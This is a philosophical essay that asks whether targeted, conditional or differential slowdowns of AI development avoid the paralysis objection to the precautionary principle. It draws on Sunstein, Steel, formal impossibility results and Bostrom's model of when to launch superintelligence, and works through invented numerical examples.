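# Whether targeted, conditional or differential AI slowdowns escape the paralysis objection

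## The objection that precaution forbids every option

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with serious harms that nobody can yet prove or rule out. The rules share the idea that uncertainty about such a harm is no reason to delay acting against it. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) traces this idea to West German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and reports that variations on it later entered at least fourteen international documents. Much of the principle's appeal comes from past failures to regulate. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that officials long disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because no one had proved the connection. When the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

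The precautionary principle has since been applied to artificial intelligence, and so has the paralysis objection to it. The objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions it requires, because precautions carry risks of their own. For example, a pause in AI development might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also hold back cures and defences, so the principle would both recommend and forbid the pause. Several proposals for slowing AI are narrower than a general pause. Whether they avoid the objection depends on how it works and which forms of the principle it applies to.

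### A weak version and a strong one

Most formulations of the precautionary principle have three parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels uncertainty, harm and action. Each version specifies how strong the evidence must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. The two most frequently quoted versions specify these quite differently.

Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in June 1992, covers only threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Where such a threat exists, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against it. The principle does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. It requires only as much precaution as each state's capabilities allow, and a state can still decline to act because the remedy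 costs too much.

The second formulation is a statement agreed on by 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The text, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), drops most of Rio's limits. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious. Precautionary measures "should be taken", with no mention of their cost. The proponent of an activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof.

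The last change matters most in practice. Under Rio, people worried about a new chemical still have to identify a serious threat and an affordable way to reduce it. Under Wingspread, the manufacturer has to prove that the chemical is harmless. How hard that is depends on what counts as proof, and some advocates set a very strict standard. Sunstein quotes the president of Friends of the Earth telling a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that risky activities should stop until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Few new technologies could meet that standard. The Wingspread participants also called for examining the full range of alternatives, including "no action", but they gave no rule for choosing when every alternative threatens some harm.

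### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's. He regards them as close to a truism, useful mainly against companies and politicians who demand certainty before they will spend anything. He criticizes a strong version, under which regulators must act whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic costs are high. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility.

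Against that version his argument takes four steps:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a plausible risk of serious harm.
2. Leaving a hazard unregulated creates such a risk.
3. Regulating the hazard also creates such a risk.
4. So the strong principle forbids both regulating and not regulating.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Sunstein supports in several ways. Regulation can deprive people of a benefit, as when slow drug approval keeps good medicines from patients along with bad ones. It can also replace one hazard with another, since a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Finally, it costs money, and some economists think that large costs shorten lives by making people poorer. One estimate he cites is a death for every $7.25 million of spending. He does not vouch for that number, but his argument doesn't require it to be right, because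 anyone who applies the precautionary principle to a pollutant on speculative evidence must also apply it to the regulation on equally speculative evidence.

In his example of arsenic in American drinking water, the strong principle rules out both the old limit and the proposed stricter one. The old limit was fifty parts per billion, and in the worst case it might have caused over a hundred deaths a year. The proposed limit of ten would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close local water companies and send their customers to private wells, where arsenic levels could be higher. On the estimate above, the spending alone could cause nearly thirty deaths.

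A limit of twenty-five would leave some of the arsenic in the water and impose some of the cost. The remaining arsenic and the cost each carry a plausible risk of death, and the strong version of the principle, as Sunstein states it, has no threshold below which a risk stops counting. He calls the principle paralyzing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". His objection covered moderate measures from the start, so proposing a more moderate one is not enough to answer it.

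The argument does not show that the risks on each side are equal. A regulator might be confident that the old arsenic limit killed ten times as many people as the new one would. The strong principle cannot take that difference into account, because it forbids or permits options without comparing their risks. Sunstein concedes that amending the principle could remove the problem, for instance by letting officials weigh one risk against another, but he thinks it would then lose most of what made it distinctive and start to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. By *Precautions & nature* (2008), he was calling the strong forms incoherent. The next section discusses a reply from the philosopher Daniel Steel that keeps more of the principle.

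Sunstein considers one other reply to the objection that bears on AI. When nobody can put a probability on an outcome, decision theorists often recommend the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule called minimax (or maximin). He allows that precaution may amount to this rule, and that the rule is sometimes sensible, but says that defenders of precaution should then argue for it directly. The rule would not settle much by itself if each option's worst case is a catastrophe.

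Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle gives no direction, and that many people still find it a useful guide because they see only part of the situation, through what he calls a narrow viewscreen. People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so they notice a new danger but barely notice a missed benefit. They also tend to focus on hazards that come easily to mind, and they consider one problem at a time, neglecting the remedy's effects elsewhere. The principle then seems to give a clear instruction, but that instruction is determined by which risks they look at. He finds that countries are selective in the same way, with Europe more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease. This is a fair account of why the principle appeals to people, but it doesn't establish which of the neglected risks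 are large.

### The same argument about AI

The AI version concerns AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. It runs as follows:

1. A strong precautionary principle forbids any course of action that plausibly leads to catastrophe, even on speculative evidence.
2. Building advanced AI plausibly leads to catastrophe.
3. Forgoing or delaying advanced AI plausibly costs lives on a vast scale, or leaves some other catastrophe unprevented.
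4. So a strong precautionary principle forbids building advanced AI and also forbids pausing it.

The second premise rests mostly on the fear that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting arguments, takes a precautionary approach, arguing that states should set conservative limits rather than risk overshooting the dangerous threshold, because no one knows where it lies. Even a reader who thinks the danger is remote could accept the premise, which requires only that the danger be plausible.

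Opponents of rapid development often grant the third premise too, or at least state it clearly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which looks for conditions under which countries would agree to a moratorium, begins by saying that AI could bring enormous benefits to science, medicine and the economy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for speed before arguing against it. According to that case, AGI could cure diseases, counteract ageing and improve the decisions societies make. Slower development might also slow alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, if that research depends on studying the most capable models. A later section considers the hard question of how many people would die because of a delay.

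A pause may also increase the danger that prompted it. In the mathematical model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory that stops without learning anything about safety, and whose computing power stays fixed, merely lengthens its exposure to risk. If its computing power keeps growing during the pause, it passes later milestones faster than it otherwise would. It then spends less time at each dangerous stage, and this can reduce exposure by more than the pause added. But the paper also reports a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that an overhang of computing power left idle under an international agreement could bring a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. A pause could therefore raise or lower the risk, and the possibility that it raises the risk is enough for a strong precautionary principle to forbid it.

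The third premise therefore contains two claims, and one is easier to resist than the other. The first is that a pause forgoes benefits. A defender of precaution can answer that the principle concerns harms people cause, and that failing to invent a cure does not cause a disease. Sunstein would reply that the patients still die, and that ignoring them is the narrow view he criticizes.

the reply is a strong one, though it turns on a view about causing and allowing harm that neither Rio nor Wingspread settles. The other claim is that a pause creates new danger, through an overhang for example. Redefining harm does nothing against that one.

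### Precaution for and against AI regulation

Three law professors in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), make the fullest legal case for applying precaution to AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the threat of human extinction. They first point out that the precautionary principle now extends beyond environmental law to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety. They then argue that extinction is plainly serious and irreversible, so scientific disagreement does not justify waiting. To show that precaution requires states to act rather than merely permitting them to, they rely on a 2011 opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which linked precaution to the general duty of due diligence. They say human rights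 tribunals could hear complaints under the right to life.

The article's own notes show that parts of this are open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution is a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues also concede that shifting the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. They still call it logical to shift the burden to AI developers, and would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. The paralysis objection does not apply to Rio's wording, on which the duty to regulate largely rests, but it applies fully to the demand for complete understanding, which is much closer to Wingspread.

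They answer the objection by noting that Sunstein himself accepts precaution against catastrophe. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. It calls for a large margin of safety, achieved by the least costly means. This is a good answer to critics who cite Sunstein as an authority against regulating AI, but a weaker one to the AI version of his argument. If a pause might leave a different catastrophe unprevented, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle applies to the pause as well.

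The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued against precaution in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It was responding to moves such as a 2017 European Parliament resolution that called for precaution in AI and robotics research. ITIF favoured an "innovation principle", which holds that most new technologies do good and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should let them proceed and add targeted rules where problems appear. It cited genetically modified crops as an example of the harm precaution can do. By ITIF's account, bans raised food prices, and delays in approving the crops caused thousands of deaths in African countries.

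Sunstein objects that the strong principle gives no guidance, while ITIF objects that following it leads to bad results. ITIF's objection depends on how large the risks are, and ITIF accepted that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. The disagreement was over whether AI belongs in the same class. In 2019 ITIF thought it obvious that AI did not, and dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about AI as nonsense. That part of the report is less convincing now that governments and AI developers discuss catastrophic risk openly, but its point that precaution has drawbacks still holds.

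### Four narrower proposals

The AI version of the objection applies most easily to a blanket pause, which would halt AI development without distinguishing between systems, uses or levels of danger. But it can also apply to a partial slowdown, which might leave some of the danger in place and delay some of the cures, just as a moderate arsenic limit would leave some poison and some expense. Four proposals try to do better by choosing more carefully what to slow. A frontier pause halts or slows the training and development of only the most capable general models. A conditional halt is an advance commitment to stop if a stated sign of danger appears and to resume once a stated condition is met. A capability restriction limits one dangerous ability of an AI system, or who may use it, and leaves the other abilities available. Differential development changes the order in which technologies arrive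 by delaying dangerous ones, speeding up protective ones, or both.

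## What a narrower slowdown must show

Critics of the precautionary principle often argue that its weak versions are trivial, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions, and that its strong versions are incoherent, for the reasons Sunstein gave. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), calls this the dilemma objection and looks for a version of the principle that avoids both problems.

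A narrower AI slowdown faces a practical form of the same dilemma. If its side effects are dangerous enough, the principle used to justify it also counts against it. If it is mild enough to have no serious side effects, it may not prevent anything.

### Replies that Steel rejects

Most answers to the dilemma try to show that strong precaution is coherent. Steel thinks several of them fail, and his reasons also apply to AI.

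One answer to the paralysis objection is to ignore any risk for which the evidence falls below a fixed threshold. This rules out far-fetched fears, but Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own harms also reach the threshold. For example, an advocate of an AI pause might require a plausible mechanism before taking a danger seriously, but the contradiction remains if the pause could lead to disaster through an equally plausible mechanism.

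The philosopher Per Sandin suggested that the principle applies only to the danger at issue in a given context. When a doctor prescribes antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, Sandin argued, the possibility of breeding resistant bacteria does not count against the prescription. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and significant harm, and he thinks Sandin's answer only confirms Sunstein's complaint that people fixate on one threat at a time. It would be just as arbitrary to defend an AI pause by setting aside its effects on medicine because the topic is loss of control.

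Other defenders appeal to the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it, which also came up in the AI version of the objection. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to rescue them. But Steel notes that a government acts when it regulates, so it does any harm the regulation causes. The case for regulating rests on the supposedly weaker duty to protect people, so the distinction works against regulators, including a government that orders AI companies to stop work. It might be more useful to a company that stops voluntarily, since the company really is refraining from something.

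Finally, defenders often say that precautions need not be bans. Steel agrees and thinks this idea, usually called proportionality, is the key to the problem, but he says it is not an adequate answer as it stands. A moderate precaution can also trigger the principle, as the arsenic example showed, so calling an AI slowdown "targeted" does not show that it escapes the paralysis objection.

### Consistency and efficiency

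Steel's own solution is to let the evidence, the harm and the precaution in a precautionary principle vary, and he calls each combination a version of the principle. One of his examples bans any activity that could possibly lead to irreversible harm. Another calls for a substitute, if a feasible one exists, when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm.

He then makes proportionality more precise by dividing it into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against that precaution. Efficiency requires policymakers to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

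Steel's treatment of climate change, which Neil Manson summarizes in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is an example of this test. Steel says that climate change could reasonably count as catastrophic, because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax would reduce global economic output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, which he does not regard as a catastrophe. A version of the principle that applies only to catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also recommending against it, because the tax's costs fall below the threshold for harm.

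Policymakers only have to check the tax's side effects against the same thresholds they applied to climate change. Unlike in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, they don't have to show that the tax's expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

People may choose thresholds to suit the answer they want. Steel limits this with the Meta-Precautionary Principle, under which scientific uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. A government could not, for example, do nothing for decades while scientists looked for proof of danger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he supports the principle with many historical cases in which delay caused serious and lasting harm. He also finds that supposed cases of excessive precaution often involved little or no regulation, as when American products containing saccharin had to carry a warning label.

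That history may not extend to AI. Boyer (2019), in his *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, observes that the history covers catastrophes in public health and the environment, whereas Steel applies his principle much more widely. He adds that Steel has not provided a rule that anyone could apply without value judgments. Manson similarly complains that Steel never explains what makes something a catastrophe or how to compare an economic catastrophe with a medical one. This omission matters much more when the harm on each side is a large number of deaths than in the carbon tax case, where the harms on the two sides are far apart.

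### A worked example

The following example uses invented circumstances to show how the consistency test applies to AI. Take a version of the principle with these three parts:

- **Evidence:** scientists can trace a route from the activity to the harm, with at least some evidence for every step.
- **Harm:** at least 100 million deaths.
- **Precaution:** stop the activity or restrict it significantly.

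It resembles a version Steel favours, under which an activity should be "phased out or significantly restricted" if it could lead to catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism.

Suppose that training ever more capable general models meets both conditions, because developers could lose control of one. A government responds with a blanket pause, which also halts work on the AI tools that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Existing models remain available, and someone could use one to design a virus that the outdated screening misses. If there is some evidence for every step of that route, and the resulting pandemic could kill 100 million people, the pause meets both conditions too. The version of the principle that justified the pause now also justifies rejecting it, so the pause fails the consistency test.

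Now suppose the government stops only the training of general models above a certain size. Developers can keep improving the screening tools, so the pause doesn't open this route to a pandemic. Some software arrives late and some patients wait longer for treatment, but in this example those delays cause fewer than 100 million deaths. (The next section covers whether real delays would stay below such a threshold.) The frontier pause passes unless it has another side effect that meets both conditions.

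The frontier pause might itself lead to a harm as large as the one it is meant to prevent. If an overhang of computing power built up and the government then lifted the limit all at once, developers might lose control of a far more capable model. If there were some evidence for every step of that route, the frontier pause would fail too, though the government might avoid this by raising the limit gradually. To make a slowdown consistent, its designers therefore have to look for every route from it to a harm that large, rather than only exempt a few useful tools.

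The result also depends on the thresholds. If a conceivable route were enough, the frontier pause would fail, since anyone can imagine a plague that only a larger model could have stopped. Every other option would fail too, which is Sunstein's result. If the principle required proof, it would not count against the blanket pause, but it would not recommend one either, because nobody has proved that AI will cause a catastrophe. A version of the principle can support a slowdown only if the danger from AI meets both thresholds and every side effect of the slowdown falls short of at least one.

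### Cheap precautions and easy cases

A government could also pass the consistency test by doing very little. It might only require developers to notify an official before training a large model. A version of the principle with the same thresholds and a milder precaution could recommend this rule. The rule would have no catastrophic side effects and would cost less than a frontier pause, so efficiency, taken literally, favours it even if it leaves the danger almost unchanged.

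Steel would presumably object that a notification rule is too weak a response to a threat of 100 million deaths, since he holds that the strength of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. But his consistency requirement limits how harmful a precaution can be, and his efficiency requirement favours cheaper ones. Neither sets a minimum for how much a precaution must protect. The triviality that critics found in weak versions of the precautionary principle can therefore return in the choice of precaution.

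The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's defence of precaution runs into a similar problem. He bases it on maximin, the worst-case rule that Sunstein discussed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule's weakness with a choice between an option that pays either 7 or 6 and another that pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst payoff is 6 rather than 5. That choice looks absurd if the higher payoff in each pair has a 99 per cent chance, since the expected payoffs are then 6.99 for the first option and 14.90 for the second.

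Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Steel restates the conditions more strictly, requiring that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe and involve giving up very little. He accepts that precaution is coherent in such cases but objects that they are too easy, because the precaution would be justified under many decision rules that usually lead to different choices. Most real precautions are unreliable or require large sacrifices, so Gardiner's cases offer little guidance on whether to take them.

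AI slowdowns are hard to judge by Gardiner's conditions. A blanket pause has trouble meeting the second condition, because people care a lot about the cures and growth they might lose. A notification rule requires people to give up little, but it doesn't guarantee that a catastrophe will be prevented. In general, narrowing a slowdown reduces what people give up but makes it less certain to prevent a catastrophe. Gardiner's conditions don't determine how much certainty to give up for a smaller loss.

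### Formal arguments about catastrophe

A precaution that passes Steel's test does not conflict with the version of the principle that justified it. It may still conflict with other rules of rational choice. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proved two impossibility theorems. The more powerful one combines four premises, which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains in plain terms:

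- **Precaution:** if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, the safer act is preferable. The two catastrophes must be equally bad, and neither may be negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs:** a change in the likelihood of ordinary outcomes can exactly balance some change in the likelihood of a catastrophe. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
- **Dominance:** if one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible situation, the other act is not preferable.
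- **Ordering:** a decision-maker can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

These premises cannot all be true. Peterson rejects precaution, but the theorem does not by itself show which premise is at fault.

Boyer-Kassem, who also reviewed Steel's book, raises three objections to Peterson's argument. First, Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, while precaution often concerns surprises, such as the discovery that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer. Second, the premise about precaution covers only each act's most likely fatal outcome. Third, the premise about trade-offs assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe, which many defenders of precaution deny. After Peterson replied, Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been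 Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

The objection about trade-offs is the most important for AI. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify a greater risk of catastrophe can raise it, but it is harder for advocates of a narrower slowdown to do so, because they usually want some AI development to continue for its benefits. Unless that development carries only a negligible risk, they have accepted a trade-off.

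Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, says that most people endorse AI research despite its catastrophic risks because it promises fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses. Steel had objected that nobody could say which benefits *exactly* balance a given increase in risk, especially without numerical probabilities. Stefánsson shows that a similar impossibility result follows even if we assume only that the benefits sometimes at least make up for the risk.

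A precautionary rule might allow trade-offs by ignoring small increases in risk. In a series of twenty AI models, each slightly more dangerous and much more useful than the one before, the rule would favour every new model over its predecessor because each increase in danger is too small to count. But the total increase is large enough to count, so the rule would also favour the first model over the twentieth. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. A regulator who compared each new model only with the previous one could approve the whole series without ever deciding that the total risk was acceptable.

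Alternatively, the rule might ignore all risks below a fixed threshold. Stefánsson finds that this preserves transitivity but violates another condition. As a result, regulators would have to jointly evaluate every policy and product they will ever consider, instead of evaluating each one separately. He admits that this is not feasible.

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends Peterson's theorems to cases where people cannot compare some likelihoods or values. One example is whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay improvements in the lives of millions. Stewart's version of the stronger theorem drops dominance and ordering and needs only two premises: a precautionary rule that rejects an option whenever it is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the claim that at least one such option is acceptable.

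The contradiction is plain when put this way, and a strict defender of precaution can avoid it by denying that any such option is acceptable. The theorem is still useful because it shows that uncertainty and incomparable values do not remove the conflict. A rule with a catastrophe threshold must either refuse every substantial increase in catastrophic risk, whatever the benefits, or allow exceptions.

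Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and applying precaution second. The rule keeps only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. It then selects the remaining option whose lowest expected value across all reasonable estimates is highest.

Some invented numbers show how this could favour a narrower slowdown. Suppose unrestricted AI development brings benefits worth 50, a frontier pause brings 30 and a blanket pause brings none. A catastrophe does harm worth 1,000. The frontier pause removes three quarters of the risk, and the blanket pause removes all of it. If reasonable estimates of the original risk run from 1 to 10 per cent, the blanket pause is never the best option, and the rule eliminates it. At a risk of 10 per cent, the expected value is −50 for unrestricted development and 5 for the frontier pause, so the rule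 selects the frontier pause. If the estimates run up to 20 per cent, however, the blanket pause survives the first step and the rule selects it in the second.

Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Steel take the opposite order in their lexical utility model. It gives every outcome two scores: the first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The rule selects the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. This answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis because, if both pausing and continuing could end in catastrophe, the rule selects whichever is less likely to.

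Under this model, though, a blanket pause is better than a frontier pause if it leaves even a slightly lower overall chance of catastrophe, regardless of how many cures are at stake. A frontier pause could be better only if it is at least as safe, for instance because it allows defensive work that a blanket pause would halt.

Stefánsson has since argued that the lexical model faces a trilemma, which also applies to the worked example above. With a sharp threshold of 100 million deaths, the model gives extreme weight to a tiny difference, because one additional death turns an outcome that benefits can outweigh into one that they never can. A vague threshold avoids this jump, but a series of small steps can then lead to circular preferences, as in the series of models. If the rule instead permits neither option when it is unclear which should win, it leads back to paralysis.

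A threshold of human extinction largely avoids the problem of counting deaths, because extinction is arguably different in kind from near-extinction. But the same trilemma arises for probabilities. Without a cut-off for negligible chances, the lexical model would let a tiny increase in the chance of extinction outweigh any benefit, and any cut-off must again be either sharp or vague. Stefánsson grants that these are theoretical problems and that the model may still work better in practice than a calculation for which nobody has reliable numbers. These problems are a reason to distrust any AI policy whose justification depends on a small change in the threshold.

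### Consistency and protective force

Anyone defending a narrower slowdown must therefore establish whether the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it also recommends against it, and how much of a blanket pause's protection it keeps.

The answer to the second question is its protective force, the share of a blanket pause's risk reduction that the narrower measure keeps. As a formula:

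Protective force = (risk with no slowdown − risk with the narrower measure) ÷ (risk with no slowdown − risk with a blanket pause)

The risk here is the danger that prompted the slowdown, such as loss of control. Suppose that it is 10 per cent with no slowdown and 2 per cent with a blanket pause. The options from the worked example might then compare as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Measure | Consistent? | Remaining risk | Protective force |
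|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket pause | No | 2% | 100% |
| Frontier pause, lifted gradually | Yes | 4% | 75% |
| Notification rule | Yes | 9.6% | 5% |

The notification rule would be preferable on efficiency alone. Measuring protective force as well shows how much protection a government would give up by choosing that rule. How much protection is enough remains a value judgment, which depends partly on what the government would have to sacrifice for the extra protection.

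Nobody can measure these risks precisely for AI, so estimates of protective force will often be rough rankings or ranges. Protective force can also exceed 100 per cent if a blanket pause creates an overhang that a narrower measure avoids. It may depend little on how much AI development a measure covers. A limit on a handful of very large training runs could remove most of the danger, or hardly any if developers soon reach the same capabilities with smaller runs.

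## When delaying advanced AI costs more than it saves

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to around 60 million more deaths. The AI version of the paralysis objection depends heavily on this possibility, because a pause that led to so many deaths might itself count as a catastrophe.

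In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence if they want long, good lives. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

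His models count only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He leaves future generations for later work and says the results don't imply any particular policy.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence is launched, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07 per cent a year, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant risk, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

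Suppose a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching then gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching gives the higher average if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40) and m1 the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching beats never launching if:

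*x* < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these cut-offs:

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row covers a world in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it cures some diseases but does nothing about ageing.

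Bostrom wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even if the danger is great, and he was not suggesting that people should accept a 97 per cent risk. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, he told commenters that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily.

The figure is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. One commenter pointed out that the model gives everybody the longer life, although the treatments might reach only the rich. If one person in a hundred received them and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average would be 53.6 years and the cut-off would drop to 25 per cent. The cut-off also drops if people value distant years less. With a yearly discount rate of 3 per cent, Bostrom's formula gives a cut-off of about 44 per cent. This is consistent with his own results, which show that at that rate, if safety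 never improves, launching is better than never launching when the risk is 20 per cent but not when it is 50 per cent.

The risks are still enormous. Changing the assumptions about medicine or time preference makes the benefits of superintelligence smaller, but they are still large enough to matter. Targeted, conditional and differential slowdowns would only postpone those benefits, so the harm from delaying superintelligence is more relevant to them than the harm from never launching it.

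### The condition for waiting

Bostrom's second model lets people wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1

P(t) is the probability that a launch at time t kills everyone. The first term is the ordinary life people can expect before the launch. The second term multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

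Waiting is worthwhile as long as E(t) is still rising. Differentiating the formula and rearranging it gives a simple condition:

yearly fall in P > m0 × (1 − P) − m1

Bostrom solves for the best launch date and doesn't state the condition this way. He also didn't do the calculations below, which apply the condition to his basic model, without discounting or changes in quality of life.

The right-hand side is the net loss from waiting a year. A person has a chance m0 of dying during that year, but they lose the longer life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the model multiplies m0 by 1 − P. They also gain a year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of what a successful launch would bring. If the risk is 20 per cent, the net loss is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or 0.0193. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points.

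Some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are listed below. The rates of safety progress are relative, so progress of 10 per cent a year reduces a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent after one year.

| Yearly safety progress | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
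| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, researchers soon remove most of the danger, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. At an initial risk of 20 per cent, progress of 10 per cent a year is barely enough to justify waiting. The best wait is then eight months, and the risk at launch is still more than 18 per cent.

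At least one value in the full table is wrong. For an initial risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the table gives 14.3 years. A commenter who rebuilt the model got 31.4 years, and Bostrom's formula gives the same result.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. For an initial risk of 50 per cent and yearly progress of 10 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years in the basic model. A 3 per cent discount rate lengthens it to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it shrinks to 6.7 years. He also accounts for most people valuing an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. This raises the wait to 8.4 years, after which the chance that the launch kills everyone is still about one in five.

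### What a narrow pause changes

A frontier pause should do less harm than a blanket pause, since work on medical AI can continue. Suppose this work raises remaining life expectancy from 40 to 50 years, so that m0 falls from 1/40 to 1/50. At a risk of 20 per cent, a year's wait is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.02 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.5 percentage points, instead of 1.9. If safety work reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from eight months to about two and a half years.

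Exempting medicine from a pause helps less than one might expect, because most of the extra life in Bostrom's model comes from superintelligence, which a frontier pause could delay as long as a blanket pause would. Ten more years of life expectancy is also a generous assumption for a short pause. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach many people.

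Over a longer period, medicine could make much more difference. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive now could expect to live to see it. One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he admits that it could push the best launch date back considerably. Another called the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy, because less general and less autonomous AI could also bring large benefits. Both complaints seem fair, and they matter a lot for narrower slowdowns, whose defenders are counting on this kind of progress.

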